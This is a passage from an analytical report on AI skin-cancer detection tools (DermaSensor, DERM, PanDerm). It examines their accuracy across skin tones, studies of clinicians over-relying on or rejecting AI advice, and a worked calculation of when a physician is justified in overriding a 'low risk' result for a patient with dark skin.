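The FDA compared the device with the trial's primary care physicians, who had correctly identified 8 of the same 12 lesions, and described the data as "suggestive of a margin of safety". The device identified two more lesions than the physicians did, which is weak support even for that cautious wording because the physicians' confidence interval runs from about 35% to 90% and overlaps heavily with the device's.

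The summary also describes a study in which 77 physicians judged photographs of pigmented lesions before and after seeing the device's result. The FDA concluded that the device improved their performance on types I to VI, but its own figures don't support that conclusion for all six types. The study included only two lesions of type IV, three of type V and none of type VI. Once the physicians saw the device's result, their sensitivity for melanoma fell from 73% to 58% for type IV and rose from 46% to 48% for type V, though neither change means much with so few lesions.

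### The 96% and 92% figures

Trade publications often give more reassuring numbers for DermaSensor. CancerNetwork (2024), for example, reports a sensitivity of 96% in skin types I to III and 92% in types IV to VI. The figures are correct, but they combine all three cancers the device is meant to detect, and melanoma is the least common.

DermaSensor's *Clinical Compendium 2025* (2025) gives the exact values as 96.5% for types I to III and 92.2% for types IV to VI, but not the number of cancers behind each. The device flagged 214 of 224 high-risk lesions overall, and the percentages are consistent with 167 of 173 in types I to III and 47 of 51 in types IV to VI. CancerNetwork mentions 48 cancers in the darker group, not 51, which may come from an earlier count.

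Excluding the melanomas and severely atypical moles leaves the basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas. The device flagged 37 of the 39 in skin types IV to VI and 135 of the 137 in types I to III. The 92% therefore mostly reflects how well it detects these two cancers, which are less dangerous than melanoma. It detected them well in both groups, but with only 39 cases in the darker group, its true sensitivity to them there could be as low as about 83%.

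The difference between 96% and 92% sensitivity could easily be due to chance. If the device had missed two cancers in skin types IV to VI instead of four, its sensitivity there would also have been 96%. But as measured, it missed cancers more than twice as often in the darker group (about 8%) as in the lighter one (3.5%).

The device correctly cleared 25.1% of harmless lesions in skin types IV to VI and 18.7% in types I to III. Its AUC was almost the same in both groups, at 0.764 and 0.779. The device may give slightly lower scores on darker skin, which would explain why it ranks lesions about equally well in both groups but clears more of them on darker skin, including cancers. If larger studies confirmed this, the company could correct the problem with a lower cut-off for patients with darker skin.

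DermaSensor draws a stronger conclusion from the same data. The company says its device's sensitivity is consistent across skin types, and it describes image-based tools as subject to skin-type bias. The physical argument for this contrast has some merit, because the device measures how tissue scatters light rather than using a photograph. But the company also acknowledges that the trial had few cancers of each kind and little racial diversity.

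The main reason to doubt the comparison is that nearly all the participants were White, so "types IV to VI" in this trial mainly means people with olive or tanned skin. The results provide very little evidence about patients with dark brown or black skin.

The device's label is more cautious than its marketing. It warns that there is less data on sensitivity for melanoma in skin types IV to VI, and that the decision to refer patients with these skin types and suspicious pigmented lesions "should be primarily based on clinical concern". The FDA also required the company to run further tests after the device went on sale. According to Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation*, the patients in these tests must come from demographic groups representative of the US population. The compendium, published almost two years after the authorisation,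 still relies on the original trial for its figures on skin of colour.

### DERM and the problem of overall figures

The published post-deployment figures for DERM, the image tool used in the NHS, come from far more patients. Both versions described earlier caught at least 96% of cancers, but those figures combine patients of all skin tones.

If two of every 100 cancers DERM assesses are in patients with dark skin, it could miss one of those two, catch 95 of the other 98, and still have an overall sensitivity of 96%. Nothing suggests that it performs this badly on dark skin, but the overall figure cannot rule it out, and NICE had little separate evidence for these patients.

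### How much evidence would be enough

To show that a tool performs similarly on dark and light skin, researchers need far more cancer cases than any of these product studies had. If a tool caught 95 of 100 melanomas in dark-skinned patients, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 89%. If it caught 190 of 200, the lower limit would rise to 91%, which would be good enough for most purposes.

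An ordinary trial will rarely find 200 cases. DermaSensor's trial had 12 melanomas and severely atypical moles in skin types IV to VI among 1,005 participants, so a trial with the same mix of patients would need nearly 17,000 people to reach 200. It would need about 200,000 people to find that many in type VI alone. Researchers can collect enough cases sooner by searching years of biopsy records, as the Stanford group did, or by pooling cases from many hospitals.

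An FDA advisory panel discussed this difficulty in 2022 and advised that developers should study all skin types but could collect some of the data on groups with few cancers after a product goes on sale. The FDA's March 2026 order covers tools for physicians trained in skin cancer. Developers must test these tools across skin types, and the label must name any group for whom the tool has not been validated or may not work as expected. Doctors should therefore be able to tell whether a tool has not been tested on a group or has had good results for it. The order does not cover DermaSensor, which belongs to a separate category of tools for physicians without that training.

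The evidence for a single product can also vary by cancer, skin tone and body site. DermaSensor has reasonable evidence on basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma in people with olive or tanned skin, very little on melanoma in people with black skin, and none on lesions on the sole of the foot. The patient in the running case has type VI skin and a changing patch on his sole, so his doctor could have inferred almost nothing about the device's accuracy for him from that trial, even if it had scored perfectly.

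## Whether clinicians can tell when the tool is wrong

When a tool's accuracy for a patient is unknown, the physician has to decide whether to believe its result. As the broken-leg argument implies, overriding the tool improves accuracy only in the kinds of cases where the physician is right more often than the tool when they disagree. Overall accuracy figures do not show which kinds those are.

Suppose a tool and a physician each sort the same 1,000 lesions into benign and malignant. The tool classifies 850 correctly, and the physician, working alone, classifies 750 correctly. They disagree on 200 lesions, and in each of those cases one of them is right.

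| Why they disagree | Lesions | Physician right | Tool right | If she always overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows something the photograph left out, such as a recent change | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 more correct answers |
| She reads the same photograph differently | 160 | 20 | 140 | 120 fewer |
| All disagreements | 200 | 50 | 150 | 100 fewer |

If she overrides the tool every time, she gets 750 right, the same as she would without it. If she overrides it only when she has extra facts, she gets 870 right, which is better than either of them alone. A dermatologist who is more accurate than the tool overall can still do worse by overriding it on a kind of lesion that she reads badly. The table counts all errors as equal, so it gives extra biopsies too much weight.

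Many studies report only how accurate clinicians are with and without AI, but their accuracy can rise simply because they copy a better tool. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians classified pigmented lesions with and without the PanDerm model. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 80% with the model, but PanDerm alone scored 81%, so their judgment added nothing measurable to its answers.

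### Accepting wrong advice

The most direct test of automation bias is how often clinicians who were right alone switch to the tool's wrong answer. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, a 2020 study, tested 12 dermatologists, who each judged 100 close-up images of melanomas and moles, first alone and then with a neural network's answer. Their sensitivity rose from 59.4% to 74.6%, and their specificity barely changed. But in about one case in ten, the dermatologist had been right and the network wrong, and in 39% of those cases the dermatologist switched to the wrong answer. The true rate is uncertain (95% interval 23% to 56%), but even 23% would be concerning.

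In *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues studied 302 physicians from 41 countries. Good AI support raised the physicians' accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, HealthExec reports, and the least experienced changed their diagnoses most often. When the researchers deliberately made the AI faulty, it misled physicians at every level of experience, including experts.

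*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect among 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists believed they were using a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because the researchers staged both the perfect start and the 30% error rate, these figures are a poor estimate of how often radiologists are misled in ordinary work.

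Human advice may mislead people nearly as easily as AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it carried.

Recent pathology studies found smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a 7% rate of automation bias, which it defines as wrong AI advice overturning a correct independent assessment. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to worsen the effect on performance. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

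A clinician who agrees with a wrong tool may have been wrong without it too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) covers 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI help. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93. In 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had already been wrong without the AI, so the matches alone don't show severe automation bias. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without the AI, while 477 diagnoses over the whole study went from wrong to right with its help.

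The pathologists mostly missed the model's errors because they found the same cases hard. This is reassuring about automation bias, but less so about human oversight. The same could happen with skin lesions if the tool and the doctor were both trained mainly on light skin. They may miss the same melanomas on dark skin, so the doctor's agreement with a "low risk" result would add little reassurance.

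### A test across skin tones

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested physicians' diagnoses of skin disease on light and dark skin. They recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians, plus some trainees and other doctors, from 39 countries. The 364 photographs showed 46 diseases and were spread almost evenly across the Fitzpatrick skin types. The diseases were inflammatory-looking conditions, such as eczema and Lyme disease, so the results apply only indirectly to moles.

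Each physician typed up to three diagnoses for a photograph. If the AI's suggestion differed, she could keep her list, add the suggestion, or make it her leading diagnosis. She then learned the correct answer. The researchers randomly gave each physician one of two AIs. The first was a real classifier that was right 47% of the time and about equally accurate on all skin types. The second gave the same classifier's suggestions after the researchers had corrected many of the wrong ones, which raised its accuracy to 84%.

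| | Dermatologists | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis right without AI, eight main diseases | 27% | 13% |
| Leading diagnosis right with the 47% AI | 36% | 22% |
| Shortfall on types V–VI without AI, all diseases | 5 points | 3 points |
| Change in the shortfall with the 47% AI | No significant widening | About 5 points wider |

The classifier was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, but it still widened the gap in generalists' accuracy between the two. Groh and colleagues suggest this happened because the AI prompts physicians to consider diseases they cannot rule out, and generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. If so, even if a tool were equally accurate across skin tones, patients with dark skin would still benefit less from it, because their doctors would be worse at recognising a correct suggestion.

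Wrong suggestions did little measurable harm. They lowered the accuracy of both groups' leading diagnoses by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance, and physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of observations. This rate is not directly comparable to the 39% in the earlier melanoma study, because most physicians in this experiment started with the wrong leading diagnosis and so had few correct ones to abandon.

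The clinicians also learned something about whether they had the weaker or the stronger AI. On 236 images where both versions made the same suggestion, dermatologists changed their lists 40% of the time with the weaker AI and 47% with the stronger one. Generalists did so 54% and 61% of the time. This learning depended on seeing the correct answer after every image. A family physician who leaves a lesion alone on a tool's advice gets no such feedback, and even a physician who senses that a tool is generally good can't tell from that which results to doubt.

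### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of over-reliance, is a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when the machine is more accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites work by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human experts for the same error rate. It also cites research where people relied on algorithms more than on other people, so neither tendency is universal.

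*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, found that 24.6% were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer and 39.4% were not. About 30% said an AI should be used for decision support only if its error rate matched that of the best dermatologist, a standard most practising dermatologists could not meet themselves.

In experiments, physicians also ignored much of the AI's correct advice. With the AI that was right 84% of the time, the primary care physicians in Groh's study gave the correct leading diagnosis in only about 31% of cases. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They showed 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs each, with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. The physicians' leading diagnoses were right 11.5% of the time without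 the AI and about 33% of the time with it.

Part of this is reasonable caution. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the share of physicians who had the right disease in their top three rose from 16% to about 60%, so many accepted the suggestion without putting it first. In a real clinic, physicians can still test for the disease they rank second. The AI in Groh's experiment also had an easier task than the physicians, because it chose among eight diseases and "other" while they had to think of the answer themselves. Even allowing for this, physicians in both experiments lost far more correct answers by keeping their own diagnoses than by accepting wrong suggestions.

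### Do explanations help?

If a tool showed why it reached a result, a clinician might notice when the reason was bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnosed patients with respiratory failure from their records and chest X-rays. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time without help. A reasonably accurate AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when a heat map showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced it.

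The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Advice from these models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw heat maps with the predictions and 231 did not. The biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which could have alerted clinicians to the bias. Seeing the heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, Healthcare Dive reports, and that gain could be due to chance.

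Of these experiments, this one most resembles the case of a skin tool that lowers a lesion's score because the surrounding skin is dark. The clinicians had a visible sign that the model was using the wrong evidence, but most apparently could not interpret it or did not act on it. Heat maps added little even when the AI was sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when heat maps were added. The second increase was too small to be significant.

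Xu and colleagues compared four kinds of output. Some people saw only the model's prediction and its confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map, similar past images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that newer ones have since replaced. Besides the physicians, they tested 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanomas from moles. The table shows the change in the public's accuracy, in percentage points.

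| What the AI showed | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar past images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. They made people follow the AI more without making them better at judging when to follow it. Written explanations still gave the best overall result, because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images. If people reacted the same way to a worse AI, showing the prediction without an explanation would work better once the AI was wrong more than about 42% of the time. A developer who tested explanations on patients with light skin could therefore choose one that harms a group for whom the tool often fails.

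By contrast, wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise. Medical students given the same task deferred to the AI more, which supports that interpretation. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time on their own, so they had very little accuracy to lose. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that they would resist a wrong answer on a lesion they had judged correctly.

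Written explanations improved the physicians' accuracy least, but the physicians' confidence then tracked their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI). That helps a doctor judge when to ask a colleague.

### Experience

The clinicians who gain most from a good tool are often the least able to notice when it is wrong. In Xu's experiment, members of the public who deferred to the AI completely had been right 65.8% of the time without it, compared with 72.5% for the rest, and deferential physicians showed the same pattern. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable to over-reliance.

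Highly experienced dermatologists can still identify lesions slightly more accurately than current research models. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared 652 physicians with three models on 1,117 cases that included rare and atypical lesions. Physicians with over ten years' experience chose the correct diagnosis from nine options 74.2% of the time. One model, PanDerm, scored 72.2% from close-up images alone, but its accuracy fell to 66.3% when it also received ordinary photographs and patient details. An older neural network scored 56.7%, and physicians with less than a year's experience scored 59.1%.

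On the simpler question of whether a lesion is malignant, however, The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports a specificity of 94% for PanDerm, against 65% for the physicians, and a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82 against 0.65. These figures imply that PanDerm's sensitivity was about 70%, so it missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions. The most experienced dermatologists had the highest sensitivity of any group. An expert who biopsies a lesion that such a model has classified as benign is therefore relying on a relative strength of experts, detecting malignancy. But separate scores do not measure how often she would be right when she and the model disagree, and a beginner would not have the same advantage.

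Some of the missed cancers are relevant to the patch on the sole. Dermatology Times reports that Anriot's team linked PanDerm's missed malignancies partly to an apparent shortage of acral melanomas, which grow on the palms, on the soles and under the nails. The physicians were mostly French, the patients were largely of European ancestry, and darker skin was underrepresented. The study is good evidence that experience helps, but it provides little evidence on whether experience gained mainly on light skin carries over to type VI skin.

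### Reducing both errors

A common proposal is that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before they see the tool's output. Xu and colleagues had some participants judge first and showed others the AI's answer from the start. When the answer came with written explanations, seeing it first raised the share of physicians who deferred completely by 19 percentage points. Among the public, the average rise was 8.4 points, which could be chance. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, although the paper reports that when the AI was wrong, participants who saw its answer first did worse. Xu and colleagues recommend judging first, which seems sensible, but the evidence that this improves diagnosis overall is limited.

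Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion does not eliminate algorithm aversion. All the physicians in Groh's study did this, and they still ignored many correct suggestions. A doctor who has already written down an answer may be inclined to defend it.

A clinic could instead keep the clinician's and the tool's judgments separate and combine them by a fixed rule. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this approach with showing clinicians the AI's advice. Combining independent judgments was 3.3 points more accurate in one skin cancer data set (95% interval 1.0 to 5.7) and 4.7 points more accurate in another, though the second interval (−3.3 to 12.1) includes no benefit. A family practice could try a version of this by having the physician record her decision before seeing the tool's result and refer any patient on whom the two disagree.

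The tool can also withhold a prediction when its confidence is low. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), when the AI's prediction was inaccurate, clinicians were right 63% of the time alone, 53% with the AI, and 62% when the AI withheld its uncertain predictions. Withholding therefore removed nearly all the harm to accuracy, but it also increased false negatives (missed disease), the more dangerous error in skin cancer. A clinic with such a tool would probably need to treat a withheld prediction as a reason to refer the patient.

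Even the layout of the screen affects whether physicians follow the tool. When Groh and colleagues moved the button for making the AI's suggestion the leading diagnosis from the top of the list to the bottom, physicians chose it 9 points less often. This made their leading diagnoses less accurate, by 12 points for dermatologists, because the AI's suggestions were mostly better than their own. If a tool is usually right, discouraging people from following it will reduce accuracy.

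Telling clinicians that a tool makes mistakes may not help them catch those mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. A general warning doesn't indicate which results to doubt.

A warning that a tool misses more cancers on dark skin would be more useful, because the physician can see whether it applies to her patient. Neither Groh's experiment nor Xu's tested such a warning. The physicians in Groh's experiment learned only that the AI was "not perfectly accurate". Both teams had also built AIs that performed fairly evenly across skin tones, so a warning about dark skin would have been misleading. A proper test would need a tool that does miss more cancers on dark skin, physicians randomly assigned to see the warning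 or not, and a count of both missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies. A physician who took the warning too broadly might also dismiss the tool's correct alarms in dark-skinned patients. Doctors do want to know a tool's limitations, which 90.2% of the Australian dermatologists rated as essential or highly important.

### The physician's own accuracy on dark skin

A physician who distrusts a tool on dark skin may also be less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, found 16 studies that compared physicians' or medical students' accuracy on light skin and skin of colour. Accuracy was lower on skin of colour in 11 studies, higher in three and not significantly different in two. Ding and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. Half the studies tested medical students, only three looked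 at misdiagnosis in real practice, and none took place where most patients have darker skin. Doctors who see dark skin every day might do much better.

Groh's results suggest that familiarity with dark skin matters for generalists' accuracy. Primary care physicians who reported seeing mostly or only white patients were 7 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, when an answer counted as correct if any of their three diagnoses was right. That is a large drop for a group whose overall accuracy was 19%.

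Physicians in the same experiment also said which patients they would send for a biopsy. For cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that can resemble eczema, both dermatologists and primary care physicians chose biopsy less often on dark skin than on light. For eczema and for pityriasis rosea, a common rash that is not life-threatening, dermatologists chose it more often on dark skin. The physicians were judging photographs, and their real decisions might differ, but the results suggest that doing more biopsies on dark skin would not help much if doctors chose the wrong lesions.

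So the physician in the running case cannot conclude that her own eye is better just because the tool is weak on type VI skin. If both read the colour and edges of the patch poorly, replacing the tool's reading with hers might not improve the diagnosis.

She can reasonably reply that she does not have to rely on her eye. The experiments confined physicians to photographs or to a fixed file about each patient. *Man, Machine, or Both?* (2026) points out that reader studies, unlike the clinic, use lesions that somebody has already selected, cropped and confirmed. In the consultation she can ask when the patch appeared and how it has changed, feel it, and look at the patient's other sole. Meehl's counsellors show that extra information does not always improve a judgment, but a patient's report that a patch has doubled in size is easy to interpret and does not depend on how well she reads dark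 skin.

A clinician can refer the patient to a dermatologist, or take a biopsy and leave the diagnosis to a pathologist. The dermatologists in Groh's study did worse on dark skin than on light, but they were still far more accurate on dark skin than the primary care physicians were on light skin. The primary care physicians seem to have sensed their own limits, since they were 4.4 percentage points more likely to ask for a dermatologist's opinion when the patient had dark skin.

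This reply doesn't help a physician who dismisses the tool's warning, because she sends the patient home based on her own reading of type VI skin.

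## When poor accuracy on darker skin justifies an override

A physician can order a biopsy or a referral instead of relying on her own eye, but she can't order one for every lesion. Whether a tool's weakness on dark skin justifies ordering one depends mostly on how likely cancer still is after the tool returns "low risk". Nobody has reliable figures for how today's products perform on type VI skin, so the probabilities and accuracy figures in the example below are invented.

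### The calculation

Suppose one in ten patches like the one in the running case is cancer. This 10% is the pre-test probability, the chance of disease before the physician knows the tool's result. She estimates it from the patient's history and the patch's appearance and location. Suppose also that the tool clears 60% of harmless lesions on skin of any color, but catches 95% of cancers on light skin and only 70% on dark skin.

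Suppose 1,000 patients with light skin and 1,000 with dark skin each have a patch of this kind. In each group, 100 of the patches are cancers and 900 are harmless.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers labelled "high risk" | 95 | 70 |
| Cancers labelled "low risk" | 5 | 30 |
| Harmless patches labelled "high risk" | 360 | 360 |
| Harmless patches labelled "low risk" | 540 | 540 |
| Chance of cancer after "low risk" | 5 in 545, or 0.9% | 30 in 570, or 5.3% |
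| Chance of cancer after "high risk" | 95 in 455, or 20.9% | 70 in 430, or 16.3% |

If the physician refers patients whenever the chance of cancer is above 3%, she should accept the "low risk" result for a patient with light skin and override it for a patient with dark skin. The two patients have the same history, the same kind of patch and the same result, but the tool is less sensitive on dark skin.

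Odds give the same answer more quickly. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. A "low risk" result multiplies the odds by the share of cancers that receive it, divided by the share of harmless lesions that do. On dark skin that is 30% divided by 60%, which halves the odds to 1 to 18. On light skin it is 5% divided by 60%, or one twelfth, so the odds fall to 1 to 108.

The example gives both groups the same pre-test probability to isolate the effect of the tool, but in reality the probabilities differ greatly. NICE's *Committee discussion* of DERM notes that melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma are 20 to 30 times more likely in people from White ethnic groups. An ordinary mole on dark skin is therefore very unlikely to be cancer, and a pre-test probability as high as 10% has to come from something about the particular lesion, such as a recent change.

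### Where the 3% comes from

A threshold for action trades off two mistakes, acting needlessly and failing to act. *The threshold model revisited* restates Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 model, in which a doctor should treat once treating has a higher expected value than not treating. This happens when the odds of disease exceed the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the benefit of treating a sick one. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the idea to other decisions, including referral. A referral threshold of 3% means odds of 3 to 97, so a doctor who uses it counts a missed cancer as about 32 times as bad as a needless referral.

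The 3% figure comes from NICE's guideline on suspected cancer. Few recommendations in the previous guideline had corresponded to a risk below 5%. NICE explains that the group writing the new one wanted to catch more cancers, weighed the financial costs and clinical drawbacks of referring more people, and agreed on 3%. The group did not derive the figure from a ratio of harms, and NICE's later *Stakeholder consultation comments table* describes the approach as consensus-based and pragmatic.

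The threshold applies to urgent referrals for suspected cancer and to urgent tests that a family doctor can order directly, such as brain scans and endoscopy. NICE set a threshold below 3% for children, without naming a figure. It did not apply the threshold to routine referrals or to tests already available in primary care, and NICE doesn't say when a family doctor should take a biopsy herself.

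For pigmented lesions, NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated in April 2026) uses a checklist instead of an estimated percentage. It recommends an urgent referral for a suspicious lesion that scores 3 or more. A change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour score two points each. A diameter of at least 7 mm, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation score one point each. If the patch on the sole has grown and is now 7 mm across, it scores 3, and a British doctor following the guideline would refer the patient regardless of his skin colour or the tool's result.

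The 3% is therefore a benchmark borrowed for this example, and the conclusion depends somewhat on it. The 5.3% chance of cancer that remains after a "low risk" result on dark skin would barely exceed the 4.8% threshold in the earlier DermaSensor example. The case for urgency would also be weak if most of that 5.3% were basal cell carcinoma, because NICE usually advises a non-urgent referral when that cancer is suspected.

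### Changing the result and the lesion

If the tool labels the same patch on dark skin "high risk", the chance of cancer is about 16%, far above the threshold. The tool's low sensitivity on dark skin means it misses cancers there, which is no reason to think its warnings are false. Even if its specificity were also poor, say 40% instead of 60%, the chance of cancer after a warning would be about 11%.

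Even if the tool flagged lesions at random, the chance of cancer would still be 10%, as it was before the test. That is high enough by itself to require a referral, so a physician who distrusts the tool completely still has no grounds to dismiss its warning. She would need evidence against cancer, such as finding that the dark patch is shoe dye that wipes off.

By contrast, poor accuracy alone cannot justify a biopsy of the small, stable mole on the forearm, no matter how bad the tool is. Suppose the pre-test probability of cancer is 0.5%. Among 10,000 such moles on dark skin, 50 are cancers, and the tool labels 15 of them "low risk" along with 5,970 harmless moles. The chance of cancer after a "low risk" result is about 0.25%. If the physician ignored the tool, the chance would be 0.5%, which is still only a sixth of the threshold.

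But that conclusion depends on the 0.5%, which the physician estimated by looking at dark skin, and many physicians read dark skin less accurately than light skin. If she cannot tell whether the true figure is 0.5% or 6%, she has a good reason to ask a dermatologist. That reason is her own uncertainty about the mole, which she would have even if she had never run the tool.

The break-even point lies between the patch and the mole. On dark skin, a "low risk" result halves the odds, so they must start at 6 to 97, a pre-test probability of about 5.8%, to end at the referral threshold of 3 to 97. On light skin, the result divides the odds by twelve, so they must start at 36 to 97, or about 27%. The tool's weakness on dark skin changes the right decision only for lesions between those two probabilities. Whatever the patient's skin color, the physician can accept "low risk" below 5.8% and should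 refer the patient above 27%.

The accuracy gap must also be large enough to justify an override. With a pre-test probability of 10%, a "low risk" result leaves more than a 3% chance of cancer only if the tool detects fewer than about 83% of cancers. A tool that detected 95% on light skin and 88% on dark skin would be worse for dark-skinned patients, and its developer should fix that, but the chance of cancer after a "low risk" result would be about 2.2%, too low to justify an override even for the patch.

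### What the reason must contain

These results suggest a four-part test for overrides based on facts about a group of patients, rather than a fact about one patient, such as a recent change in the lesion.

The physician needs evidence about the specific tool or how its developer validated it. In the example, the conclusion depended on the 70% figure. A general belief that AI does badly on dark skin doesn't provide such a figure, and it would apply equally to a tool without that problem. A measured accuracy gap is the best evidence, but a record of the test images, a warning on the label or an official request for a human check also provides some evidence about the tool.

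The evidence must apply to her patient. An accuracy figure for types V and VI is weak evidence about a patient with very dark skin if it came mostly from White people who tan easily. The site also matters, because the soles of people with very dark skin are usually much paler than the rest of their bodies. A figure based on arm moles may therefore not reflect the tool's performance for a patch on her patient's sole. If the developer never tested the tool on soles, that is probably a better reason to doubt the result than the patient's skin type.

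Poor accuracy on darker skin justifies an override only if the tool tends to make the error that the override would correct. If the tool misses cancers on dark skin, the physician has reason to doubt a "low risk" result. To doubt a "high risk" result, she would need evidence that the tool raises too many false alarms on dark skin. Even then, as the example showed, the chance of cancer may still be too high for her to send the patient home.

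Finally, an override requires a next step that gives a more reliable answer than the tool, and the remaining chance of cancer must be high enough to justify the burden of that step on the patient. A biopsy of the patch meets this condition, but a biopsy of the forearm mole doesn't, because a 0.25% chance of cancer is too small to justify it. The physician's own unaided reading of the same photograph would also fail, unless she had some evidence that she reads such lesions better than the tool.

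### When the evidence is incomplete

If a tool is known to be worse on dark skin, the physician can use its measured sensitivity in the calculation. If researchers have shown that it performs similarly on light and dark skin, skin colour gives her no reason to override it, though the patient's history still might.

However, a claim of similar performance can rest on very few cases. *Use of convolutional neural networks in skin lesion analysis* reports that its models ranked lesions about as well in non-white patients as in white ones. The comparison included 28 lesions from non-white patients, four of them malignant, and the paper acknowledges that this limits the finding. Even a tool that caught all four cancers could have a true sensitivity as low as 40%, so it is effectively untested for a doctor deciding about a non-white patient.

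How much evidence she needs depends on the decision. In the running example, she can accept "low risk" on dark skin if the tool's sensitivity there is above 83%. A test with 21 cancers and no misses would put the lower end of the 95% interval just above that figure, but a single miss would put it below. Researchers would need far more cancers, about 200, to show that the tool performs almost equally well on dark and light skin.

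The decision is hardest when the tool hasn't been tested on darker skin. Suppose a physician thinks it equally likely that the tool catches 95% of cancers on dark skin or only 70%. On average, it would then miss 17.5 of every 100. If a lesion had a 10% chance of being cancer before the tool was used, a "low risk" result would leave a 3.1% chance, just over the threshold. If she thought there was only a one in four chance of the lower figure, the remaining chance of cancer would be 2.0%. Without testing, she can't know which belief is right, so the decision is a close call. For a lesion that started at 20%, the even split would leave a 6.8% chance of cancer, and she should refer the patient.

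DERM, for example, falls between "not tested" and "shown to be similar". One of the main studies that NICE considered included no people with black skin, and in another they made up 1% of participants. More recent data from Skin Analytics, the company behind DERM, showed no missed cancers on skin types V and VI. NICE's external reviewers took this as a sign that DERM remains accurate on darker skin, but the committee thought there was too little data to be sure. Skin Analytics says that data is lacking but that there is no evidence DERM underperforms. That is accurate, but with so few cancers in the data, underperformance might go undetected.

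NICE's *Recommendations* call for a second read of benign results on black and brown skin. This fits the direction-of-error condition, because any missed cancer would be among those results. NICE's *Equality impact assessment* also records Skin Analytics' statement that it had evaluated DERM mainly on skin types I to IV and that users should be cautious with other types. A physician could cite that statement as evidence about the tool's validation even without an accuracy figure for dark skin.

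### Objections to overriding by skin tone

One objection is that doctors will confuse skin tone with race. *Considerations for Physicians Treating Skin of Color* warns against this, because skin type varies widely within every racial group and correlates poorly with race. A doctor who discounted the tool's result because a registration form listed the patient as "Black" or "Asian" would sometimes apply the 70% figure to a patient with fairly light skin. She should instead judge skin tone from the skin around the lesion, which the tool's camera records.

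Looking at the patient's skin only partly solves the problem, because most published figures use the Fitzpatrick scale, which is a poor guide to skin colour. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* lists other visual guides, including the Monk scale, with 10 shades, and a Pantone guide with 138. NICE's experts prefer spectrophotometry, but it takes special equipment, and *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* notes that researchers cannot do it from old photographs. A doctor can be fairly confident that a figure for types V and VI applies to a patient with very dark skin only if the developer has said how it classified the people in its study. For patients near the middle of the scale, skin tone is a weak reason to override the tool.

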